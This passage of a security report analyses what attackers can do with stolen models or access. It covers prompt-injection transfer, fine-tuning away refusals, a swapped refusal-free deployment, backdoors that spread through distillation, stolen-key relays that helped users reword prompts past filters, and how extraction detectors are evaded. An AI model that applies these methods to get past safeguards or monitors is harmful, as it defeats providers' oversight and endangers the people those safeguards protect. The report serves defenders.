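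The two-input spam filter from the equation-solving example has weights of 1.3863 and 2.7726 and a constant of −1.3863. A spam message with inputs of 0.6 and 0.5 gets a total of 0.83, or a 70% probability of being spam. The gradient of the loss is (−0.42, −0.84). Both signs are negative, so the attack subtracts ε = 0.25 from each input, leaving 0.35 and 0.25. The total falls to −0.21 and the probability to 45%, so the filter lets the message through.

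An attacker can change each input much less when the model has more inputs, because the effects add up. In a linear model, changing every input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the output by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, with weights of average size 0.1, changing each number by 0.01 shifts the output by about 3.

An attacker can calculate the gradient on a copy and use it against the original. For the spam filter, the step depends only on the signs of the weights, so a copy with weights of 1.2 and 3.1 would produce exactly the same altered message. A copy with some wrong signs still helps. If a linear model has 30 weights of equal size and the copy has the right sign for 25, the step moves the original's total two-thirds as far as a perfect copy's would. Larger networks aren't linear, but *Toward Understanding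 the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that different models tend to learn similar fragile features, so they fail on similar inputs.

An imitation of the model is therefore enough to build adversarial inputs. Wang and Luan trace this link between model extraction and adversarial inputs to Papernot and colleagues (2017). In the more recent *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), pictures altered using a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fooled a different classifier 78% of the time after one step of alteration and 93% after repeated steps.

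### Transfer between language models

Against a language model, the attacker has to replace whole word fragments, and can use the gradient to guess which replacements will help. Whether the altered text also works on another model depends heavily on the two models.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr planted hostile instructions in material read by AI agents that handle email, payments and travel bookings. They tuned the wording on a small public model, Qwen3-4B, and tried the successful versions on other models. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) covers instructions planted in an agent's memory. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's open Gemma models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reruns successful attacks from a public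 competition whose entrants did not have the models' weights.

| Source | Attack developed on | Success there | Tried on | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 48% to 61% | Larger Qwen3 models | 22% to 36% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 48% to 61% | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| *Trojan Hippo Bench* | GPT-5-mini | 15% to 85%, depending on the memory system | GPT-5 | 0% to 70% |
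| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | One Gemma generation | 12.3% to 33.7% | Another generation | 1.4% to 7.9% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Chosen because they worked | Other models | 44% to 81% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Qwen3 VL 235B | Chosen because they worked | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

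Small public models are evidently poor stand-ins for leading commercial ones. A copy of a robust commercial model would be much more useful to an attacker, since attacks that defeat it may also defeat competing models. The evidence that attacks transfer this way is limited, because only 44 attacks in the competition sample had broken Claude Opus 4.5.

An attacker can also distill the target into a public model to make it a better stand-in. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A comparison of 20 open models found that strong jailbreaks transferred reliably between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. The researchers then trained three student models on the answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless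 instructions.

In all three student-teacher pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student also worked on the teacher more often after the student's training than before. The training data included no teacher responses to harmful requests, so a model owner who checks only for harmful prompts would miss the preparation for such an attack. The teachers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a leading commercial model.

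A thief with the target's own weights can develop attacks directly on that model, without relying on attacks transferring from another one. But the gradient may contribute less to this advantage than it seems to. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient method used by Hofer and colleagues succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search in which another language model wrote and revised the attacks without access to the weights succeeded 45.2% of the time. In a separate test, choosing replacement fragments at random worked about as well as using the gradient to choose them.

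The bigger advantage is probably that the attacker can test attacks in private. The same search succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, but at least one attempt worked for 30% of the tasks. A customer who searches this way makes many failed attempts that the provider could notice. Someone with a copy of the model could run the search on the copy and send the provider's system only the attack that worked.

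Angell and colleagues recommend separate programs that check requests and answers, because training a model to refuse more firmly doesn't remove the weakness. These checks use computing time and sometimes block honest customers, but they are the best option because they still protect the hosted service after a theft. The owner should store them away from the weights, so that a thief can't practise against both. Replacing the model should also help, since attacks transferred poorly between Gemma generations, but few owners can train a new generation after each theft.

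### Removing safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. That training requires the weights, so someone who can only send questions to a hosted model can't do it unless the provider also sells training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more expensive. Thousands of open models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

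Removing a model's safeguards is currently cheap. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that less than $200 of training on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. It also reports a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

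Methods meant to make refusals harder to remove haven't yet stopped attackers from removing them. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested two of these methods on small models, and both failed at the smallest amount of retraining measured.

An incident in November 2026 shows how completely a model's refusals can disappear. Prime Intellect, which hosts AI models for customers, offered DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced one deployment with a copy modified to stop it refusing. The copy answered customers' requests for about 53 hours. The company later ran both versions on three standard sets of harmful prompts.

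| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The copy did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and τ-bench, a test of software tool use. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing safeguards can damage a model's performance, and these two tests can't rule out damage elsewhere. But an owner shouldn't assume that a thief who removes a model's safeguards will also make it less capable.

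The modified weights were publicly available, so the intruder needed only access to the server and did not have to steal a model. The incident therefore illustrates what anyone with a model's weights can do, whether they stole the weights or downloaded them legally. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded customers' prompts or the model's answers.

The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a thief can't easily unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One version took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. The method suits some dangers better than others, and it is still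 unclear whether a developer can remove offensive hacking skills this way without also removing the skills that defenders need.

### Whether students keep the safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they copied, but gives no measurements. There are good reasons to expect some loss. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that training a model on a specialised subject often makes it refuse far fewer harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. Angell and colleagues guarded against the same problem by adding 5,120 examples of refusals to the training data for their student models.

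That precaution also shows that a student's developer can supply safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, a model from MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, ranked close behind the two safest of the 27 models. The test was easy, because each question was asked only once and without jailbreaks, but it still shows that such a company can offer a comparatively cautious model. Whether a student refuses dangerous requests depends largely on its developer's own training, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals.

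### Finding out what the model was trained on

A captured model can also expose the people and companies whose data went into it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on notes about HIV patients, showing that someone's note was in the training set would reveal that the person has HIV.

The test relies on models usually giving higher probabilities to text they have seen before. Some text is predictable anyway, so the attacker compares the captured model with a reference model that hasn't seen the record:

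s = ln p_captured(z) − ln p_reference(z)

where z is the text and p is the probability each model gives it. Suppose the captured model gives the words of a note a typical probability of 0.30 each, and the reference gives them 0.20. The score is then 0.41 per word, which suggests that the note was in the training set. If the captured model is a retrained version of a public one, the public original can serve as the reference.

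Researchers often report the test's quality as an AUC, the chance that a random example from the training set scores higher than a random example from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to see how well the strongest attacks could do. The AUC stayed below 0.7 against models of up to a billion parameters that were trained on each text once, as is common. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the data and trained on it twice.

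Models that a company has retrained on its own records are more exposed to membership inference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for such models. On one dataset, the attack identified 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 70 billion, after training on synthetic clinical notes.

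The danger of an attacker testing whether records were in the training set depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a test flags 19.8% of the records that were in the training set and 1% of those that weren't. If half of the records on the attacker's list were in the training set, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only one record in 1,000 was, about 2% are correct. The attack therefore works better for checking a short list of likely patients than for searching a whole population.

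An attacker doesn't always need a model's weights to infer whether a text was in its training data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) used only the text that hosted models returned. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, its method identified an average of 42% of the tested texts that were in the training data, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This result deserves some caution, because outsiders can't be certain what these companies used for training.

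Exact probabilities make a bigger difference when the attacker wants to know whether a model has memorised a passage. The probability of producing the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole passage 0.5% of the time. A customer who sees only text would need about 200 attempts, on average, to see it once. An attacker with the weights can calculate that probability by running the passage through the model once.

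Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this method on 200 books and 14 open models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They checked overlapping passages throughout each book, about 27,000 of them for *The Great Gatsby*, and counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. A customer would need around 1,000 attempts to see a passage at that threshold, so checking *The Great Gatsby* this way would take about 27 million requests.

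Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and Cooper and colleagues got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from the opening words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that hosted commercial models can also reproduce long stretches of books, though often less exactly. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private letter that appears once.

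A dishonest supplier of training software can make a captured model expose far more of its training data. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) altered the training process to hide training data inside the weights. One text classifier contained 70% of its 10,000 training documents and was as accurate as before. One version of the method stores data in the last few binary digits of each weight, so the attacker needs an exact copy of the file, and rounding the weights would erase the hidden data. Another version they tested stores data in whether each weight is positive or negative, which would survive rounding.

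The surest way for an owner to protect sensitive records is to keep them out of the training data. Removing names and duplicates is an easier first step. Differential privacy still protects individual records after a theft, but it usually makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy is worth accepting for medical or financial records, but not for text that is already public.

### Altered copies

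Someone who captures a model can change it and pass it off as the original. The change may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To make a convincing forgery, the attacker needs the real file or something very close to it, because an imitation would differ in too many ways. If the model is public, the attacker can download it.

A backdoor can also spread to models trained on the altered copy's answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that a backdoor spread from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to student models with 3 billion, even when the students trained on kinds of text that the attacker hadn't planned for. A company that distils a stolen or unofficial model may therefore also copy a backdoor that someone else put in it.

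Before loading a model, a company can calculate a short fingerprint of the file and compare it with the one the developer published. This takes almost no effort and detects any change, so every company that runs other people's models should do it. A customer of a hosted service can't see the file and has to test the model's behaviour instead. Tests of ability would probably have missed the swap at Prime Intellect, but ten harmful prompts would almost certainly have exposed it if the altered deployment answered them. Neither check reliably detects a backdoor that the original developer put in.

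### Getting past fraud and malware filters

A fraudster who tests stolen cards on the bank's live fraud model risks losing a card with every mistake. With a copy of the model, the fraudster could test all 240,000 combinations of 24 hours, 500 amounts and 20 shops within seconds on a laptop, then make a payment that the copy approves. An approximate copy would also work, although it would approve some payments that the bank's model would block, since copies tend to match the original less closely on unusual inputs.

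Fraud and malware filters are harder to fool than picture classifiers in one respect, because the attacker has less control over the input. A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a purchase but can't rewrite the cardholder's spending history. A malware author can add harmless code but has to keep the program working. In a picture, the attacker can change every pixel, so high success rates on pictures probably overstate the danger to these filters.

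The bank can make a stolen copy less useful by retraining its model often, but the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Random checks are more dependable because they don't rely on keeping the model secret. If staff review 2% of approved payments at random, a fraudster who uses the same weakness 100 times has an 87% chance of having at least one payment reviewed. The bank would have to pay for those reviews and delay some honest customers, so it may want to limit them to larger payments.

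### How much public models already offer

An attacker can do much of this without stealing a model. Anyone can download a capable open language model and remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If those estimates are right, stealing a commercial model gives a criminal little more than early access to capabilities that open models are likely to have within about a year.

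The objection is largely right about general help with harmful projects, which an attacker can get from open models without stealing one. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons that went beyond what an equivalent web search found. Only four of the 27 were closed, so at least 11 of those 15 were open.

The objection is weaker for abilities that only the best models have. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* cites an evaluation by British and American government institutes in which the hosted version of Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Someone who stole one of those American models and removed its safeguards would have a much better hacking tool than anyone could download.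 Even a few months' lead could matter, because defenders need that time to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

A public model is almost no substitute for a stolen one when the attacker is targeting a particular system. A fraudster can't use a public model to learn which payments one bank approves, and attacks built on a small open model rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude. Public models also don't contain a hospital's private records. A bank's or hospital's small model may be worth little to a rival developer, but stealing it can do more harm than stealing a general chatbot that is no better than a free one. The harm can also last longer, because a patient's diagnosis stays sensitive for life, while the lead gained by stealing a frontier model shrinks as open models catch up.

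## Who pays for captured models and stolen access

Someone who steals a model, or access to one, can use it or sell it. The trade covers four kinds of goods, with much more public evidence for some than for others.

| Good | What the buyer gets | Evidence of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to hosted models | Answers at a victim's expense | Strong: prices, a seller's usage records, a lawsuit |
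| Recorded transcripts | Training data for an imitation | One named buyer, but no prices |
| Model files | A working copy | Offers of related code, but no confirmed sale of a leading model's weights |
| Employees' inside knowledge | Designs, methods and plans | Proven theft, but little to show who would buy |

Stolen access is the best-documented part of the trade, although it doesn't involve capturing a model. The trade in inside knowledge is the hardest part to judge. Linwei Ding took such knowledge from Google but is not known to have offered it for sale. A rival can also pay an insider for secrets through a salary, which looks like ordinary recruitment.

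### How thieves take access and rent it out

A customer's program identifies itself to a hosted model by sending a key. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the key is a string of 52 random characters. Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the customer gets the bill. Developers often leave keys in published code, phone apps and container images. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and passwords. Other criminals set up websites offering cheap access to leading models, then gave visitors a program that stole the logins on their computers.

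The thief tests each key to find out which models it opens and how much can be charged to it. The security company Sysdig calls this kind of theft LLMjacking. According to its *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025), the thief then loads the working keys into a relay, which forwards each customer's request with one of them. Customers pay for a password to the relay and never see the keys, so the operator can replace a cancelled key without involving them.

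Some companies run a model on their own server and forget to require a password, so a thief can use it without a key. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a chain of three operators who exploit this. The first scans the internet for open servers, the second tests them, usually within two to eight hours of a public scan, and the third sells access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Cohen and Fogel's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. That number overstates the demand for stolen computing power, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for ways into companies' files and databases.

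### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of such a business comes from a lawsuit, so much of it is still allegation. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program with a simple form for requesting pictures and a relay that attached stolen keys to the requests. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter rejected a prompt, which helped users find wording that would get through. Microsoft says the group behind the program made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

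Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which it calls Storm-2139, into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. The complaint names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

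The announcement says members collected exposed credentials from public sources, while the complaint says the precise method of theft is unknown. Neither document gives a useful figure for the damage. The complaint puts the loss at more than $5,000, but that is the threshold for a claim under American computer fraud law, not an estimate. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but by then suspected members were blaming one another.

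### Prices and losses

In early 2025, access to one relay cost $30 for 30 days. Sysdig captured the relay's usage counter after four and a half days, when customers had sent 132,651 requests and used 2.2 billion tokens. The counter showed a cost of $21,868, but that figure was calculated using the low rate for text sent to a model for every token. Sysdig assumed half the tokens were answers, which cost more, and estimated the cost at almost $50,000.

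Sysdig's figure is probably too high. The average request used about 16,700 tokens. If half of those were in the answer, it would be more than 8,000 tokens long, about twice the limit for Claude 3 Opus, the relay's most heavily used model. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the total would be about $25,000, or $165,000 over 30 days. If the relay had 500 customers paying $30 each, they would have paid about a tenth of the normal price.

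One victim was probably billed for most of the usage, because the relay listed a single Amazon key and the Claude models it reached through Amazon accounted for about four-fifths of the cost on the counter. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) warns that a thief could run up more than $100,000 a day on an expensive model, but this figure is not a recorded loss.

Discounts have stayed steep. Google's analysts found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI selling for up to 97% off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account, so they evidently expect to lose many accounts and to have spares.

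### Attackers who use the access themselves

Stolen access also lets an attacker work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

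*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an AI agent built to work this way without supervision. The security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model, and the agent's operators sent it their full instructions, which were to find new targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

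The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the report shows what the operators wanted but not how well the agent works. Symantec logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people looking for models or trying stolen keys. Between March and May 2026, decoys run by the security company Zenity caught three other operators using exposed model servers to power their own tools, two of them for automated break-ins.

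A customer can prevent much of this by requiring a password on every model server and using keys that expire quickly. A spending cap limits the damage if a thief gets in, although it may also interrupt the service on a busy day. Leaving expensive models switched off is not enough, because Sysdig saw thieves use stolen cloud accounts to switch them on. Unusual spending is a warning sign, but a company that has just adopted AI may not yet know its normal spending.

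### Transcripts and model files

SenseTime is the only named buyer of transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't give the price. Transcripts are convenient to sell because a seller with a million of them can hand over a thousand as a sample and still have almost all of them left. Anyone who rents out stolen access can collect transcripts at no extra cost. The relay in Microsoft's case logged users' prompts and saved their images, though Microsoft doesn't accuse the group of selling them.

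Documented offers of model files are much harder to find. Perhaps the closest case is from May 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP offered about 450 code repositories from Mistral for around $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about five gigabytes of internal source code for training, testing and delivering models, which is too small to include the weights of a large model. The group threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it soon.

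Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with its software packages for developers but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. At the time, no public evidence confirmed that the files offered for sale were genuine, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that similar code was on sale again in September, when Mistral denied a new breach. The second offer illustrates that paying for stolen files doesn't stop someone else from selling them again.

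### Why stolen weights are hard to sell

A buyer can't tell whether a file is genuine without running it, and a buyer who has the file no longer needs to pay. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox. Suppose a model would be worth V to a buyer who thinks the file has a probability p of being genuine. The most that buyer should pay is

p × V

If V is $1 million and the buyer believes one such offer in 50, the limit is $20,000.

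The seller could let the buyer question the model before paying, but good answers wouldn't prove that the seller has the weights, because the seller could be passing the questions to the real service with a stolen key. Showing the buyer part of the file doesn't help much, because the buyer has no original to compare it with. A trusted middleman could run the whole file and hold the payment, but they could also keep a copy.

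Anyone who buys a stolen model can resell it for less than the thief charges, and the price falls until someone posts the file for free, as people did with LLaMA and Miqu. Stolen access doesn't have this weakness, because a password to a relay stops working after 30 days and the customer has to pay again.

Running a large model is also expensive. The one-terabyte language model from the earlier examples would need at least 13 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each card rents for $3 an hour, the total is about $28,000 a month, and a seller would need more than 900 customers paying $30 a month to cover it. Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly halve the cost. Some groups avoid the cost by installing their own models on companies' hacked cloud servers, according to the Google analysts, but they lose the computing power once the company notices.

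Stolen weights also compete with free ones. In July 2026, ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face labeled as having no safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads were surely harmless, since people also use such models for fiction and research. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that many of the models were still available in November.

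### Why a fraud filter may be easier to sell

Most of these obstacles are smaller for a specialised model such as the bank's fraud filter. The filter is tiny enough to run on any laptop, and no free model can replace it.

The buyer can check the file without receiving it. The seller could predict the bank's decisions on 20 borderline payments, and the buyer could compare those predictions with what the bank does. Someone guessing at random would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The predictions would reveal at most 20 of the file's 65,568 bits, so the buyer would still have a reason to pay.

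The buyer would also want to keep the file private, because if many fraudsters used the same weakness, the bank would notice its losses and retrain the model. But the market is small, since only people who want to defraud that bank have much use for the file, and it loses value each time the bank updates the model. This argument is based on incentives rather than recorded sales, so it gives a bank reason to guard the file but isn't evidence that such a trade exists.

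### Criminal chatbots

Much of what criminals advertise as their own AI is someone else's model. ThreatDown sorts most of the products into three types: a mainstream model with a jailbreak added, access resold at a higher price, and a scam in which the seller takes the money and disappears. Its researchers examined the storefronts' code and network records in June 2026 and found that the storefronts relied on ordinary suppliers, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Models that criminals had trained themselves were extremely rare. ThreatDown sells security products and has an interest in making criminals look capable, so this finding is more credible than its warnings.

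In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined a chatbot sold on a criminal forum and concluded that it was xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. A second chatbot ran on a Mistral model, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Rapid7, another security company, describes some of these services as public models sold at inflated prices. One criminal chatbot cost $50 a week in 2026, although a buyer could have downloaded a model without safeguards for free.

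Sellers also cheat customers who buy access. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Claude logins to sell to other resellers. An advertisement for a stolen or specially trained model is therefore poor evidence that the seller has one.

### Who the buyers are

Many people who use stolen access don't plan to attack anyone. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig recorded in 2024 were role-playing, and one Russian student was using a stolen account for a university project on chatbots. Sysdig's sample came from thieves who hadn't checked whether anyone was logging their prompts, so it probably includes too few professionals. Of the seven end users in Microsoft's complaint, three did not appear to have made any prohibited images.

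Other customers use resold access to run businesses. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used it to operate more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Chinese AI developers rely on the same suppliers. One pool of fraudulent accounts carried requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A state or a large company would be the natural buyer for a leading model's weights. It has the hardware to run them and the experts to test them, and it gains nothing by reselling them to rivals. Even a price of a few million dollars would be small compared with the billions that a leading developer spends on research. Secrecy hides such sales, as it does thefts by states, so the lack of known sales is weak evidence about this part of the market. But a state with skilled hackers may prefer to do the theft itself, because a criminal seller could sell another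 copy or reveal the deal.

The owner is another possible buyer, and can recognise the file immediately, so the thief doesn't have to prove that it is genuine. TeamPCP's threat to publish Mistral's code may have been meant partly for Mistral. One group that Anthropic investigated wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of another victim's data, through extortion or a sale. Paying is a bad bargain for a model's owner, however, because the thief can't prove that no copies remain.

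The public evidence therefore falls well short of supporting the common claim that thieves sell captured models to malicious buyers. Criminals do buy access to models, and at least one company has bought transcripts, but the known leaks of leading models' weights spread for free. There is certainly demand for the best models. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. But the group wanted access to the model, and it tried to get other companies' keys for that purpose.

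## Detecting extraction and proving that a model was copied

Honest customers, resellers and thieves all reach a hosted model through the same API, so the owner must first tell them apart. The owner can then make the answers less useful for training a copy, look for proof that someone has made one, and cut off those responsible.

### Why detectors examine batches of queries

A request to prove a theorem could come from a mathematician or from a company collecting training data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that leaving steps out of the proof would harm both. Thousands of similar requests reveal more about the sender than one does, so most detectors examine a window of traffic (a batch of queries from one or more accounts).

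Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare each new window with past traffic from honest customers. Their software turns every query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for queries with similar meanings. A formula then gives any two queries x and y a similarity k(x, y) between 0 and 1. The distance between the new window and the honest traffic is

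distance = (average k within the honest traffic) + (average k within the new window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

This distance is based on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.60, both within a window and between windows. A new honest window has a distance of 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20, or 0. Extraction queries built from one template might have a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.50 to honest queries, which gives a distance of 0.60 + 0.80 − 1.00, or 0.40. The detector raises an alarm when the distance exceeds 95% of those between pairs of honest windows, so the owner doesn't need examples of attacks to set the threshold.

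The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, using windows of 1,500 queries.

| Extraction queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector works much less well on small windows. In a test on five of the combinations, with 10% extraction traffic, it caught 93.6% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of windows of 100. It also needs past traffic that is free of extraction queries. When these made up 5% of the reference traffic, which was supposed to be legitimate, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows. An attacker who works slowly and unnoticed for months could therefore contaminate the owner's reference traffic.

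Attackers can also choose queries that resemble those of honest users. In one test, this cut detection from 84% to 70% when extraction queries made up 5% of the window, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% on a real service, because the test windows of honest traffic came from the same datasets as the reference traffic. On a service used mostly for programming, a customer who starts translating contracts would also look unusual.

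*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector and two older ones on windows of 50 queries. One attack took its questions from a fixed pool in which 80% were prompts from real chatbot users. The other generated questions from templates and from the model's previous answers.

| Detector | Fixed-pool windows caught | Generated-question windows caught | Honest windows wrongly flagged |
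|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

Four honest windows are far too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest windows would get all four right one time in 16. The catch rates are more informative. They suggest that these detectors recognise unusual ways of asking questions, and that an attacker who asks what ordinary people ask can escape them. Small windows are unlikely to be the main reason attackers escape, because in the June tests the MMD detector caught nearly all windows that contained only extraction queries, even at 100 queries per window.

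### Linking accounts

If an attacker spreads 1,500 extraction queries evenly across 30 accounts, each account sends only 50, but together the queries would fill one of the June detector's windows. To combine the queries, the provider has to notice that the accounts are linked, for example because they share a payment card or network address, or send requests in a coordinated pattern.

Attackers try to hide these links. National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic's countermeasures include tools for spotting coordinated accounts and stricter identity checks for education, research and start-up accounts.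 These checks mostly affect legitimate students, academics and small companies.

Links between accounts can also be misleading, since everyone at a university may share a network address. Using links to choose which accounts to examine together is therefore safer than banning every account linked to a thief's.

### How many honest customers a detector flags

Even an accurate detector flags mostly honest customers if thieves are rare. Suppose a provider has one million customers, of whom 100 are thieves, and its detector catches 90% of thieves but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It flags 90 thieves and 9,999 honest customers, or 111 honest customers for every thief it catches. In general, the number is

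honest customers per thief caught = f(1 − s) / (d × s)

where f is the false-alarm rate, d is the detection rate and s is the share of customers who are thieves.

| Thieves among customers | At a 1% false-alarm rate | At a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 11 |

Repeated testing makes an honest customer more likely to be falsely flagged. If a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% tests an honest customer once a day, and each day's result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.997^30, or about 9%.

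The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a second, independent sign of theft before it acts. If 80% of thieves but only 1% of honest customers show that sign, the ratio of honest customers to thieves among those flagged falls from 111 to 1.4. An alarm from one detector justifies a closer look or an identity check, but rarely a ban.

### Karchmer's limit

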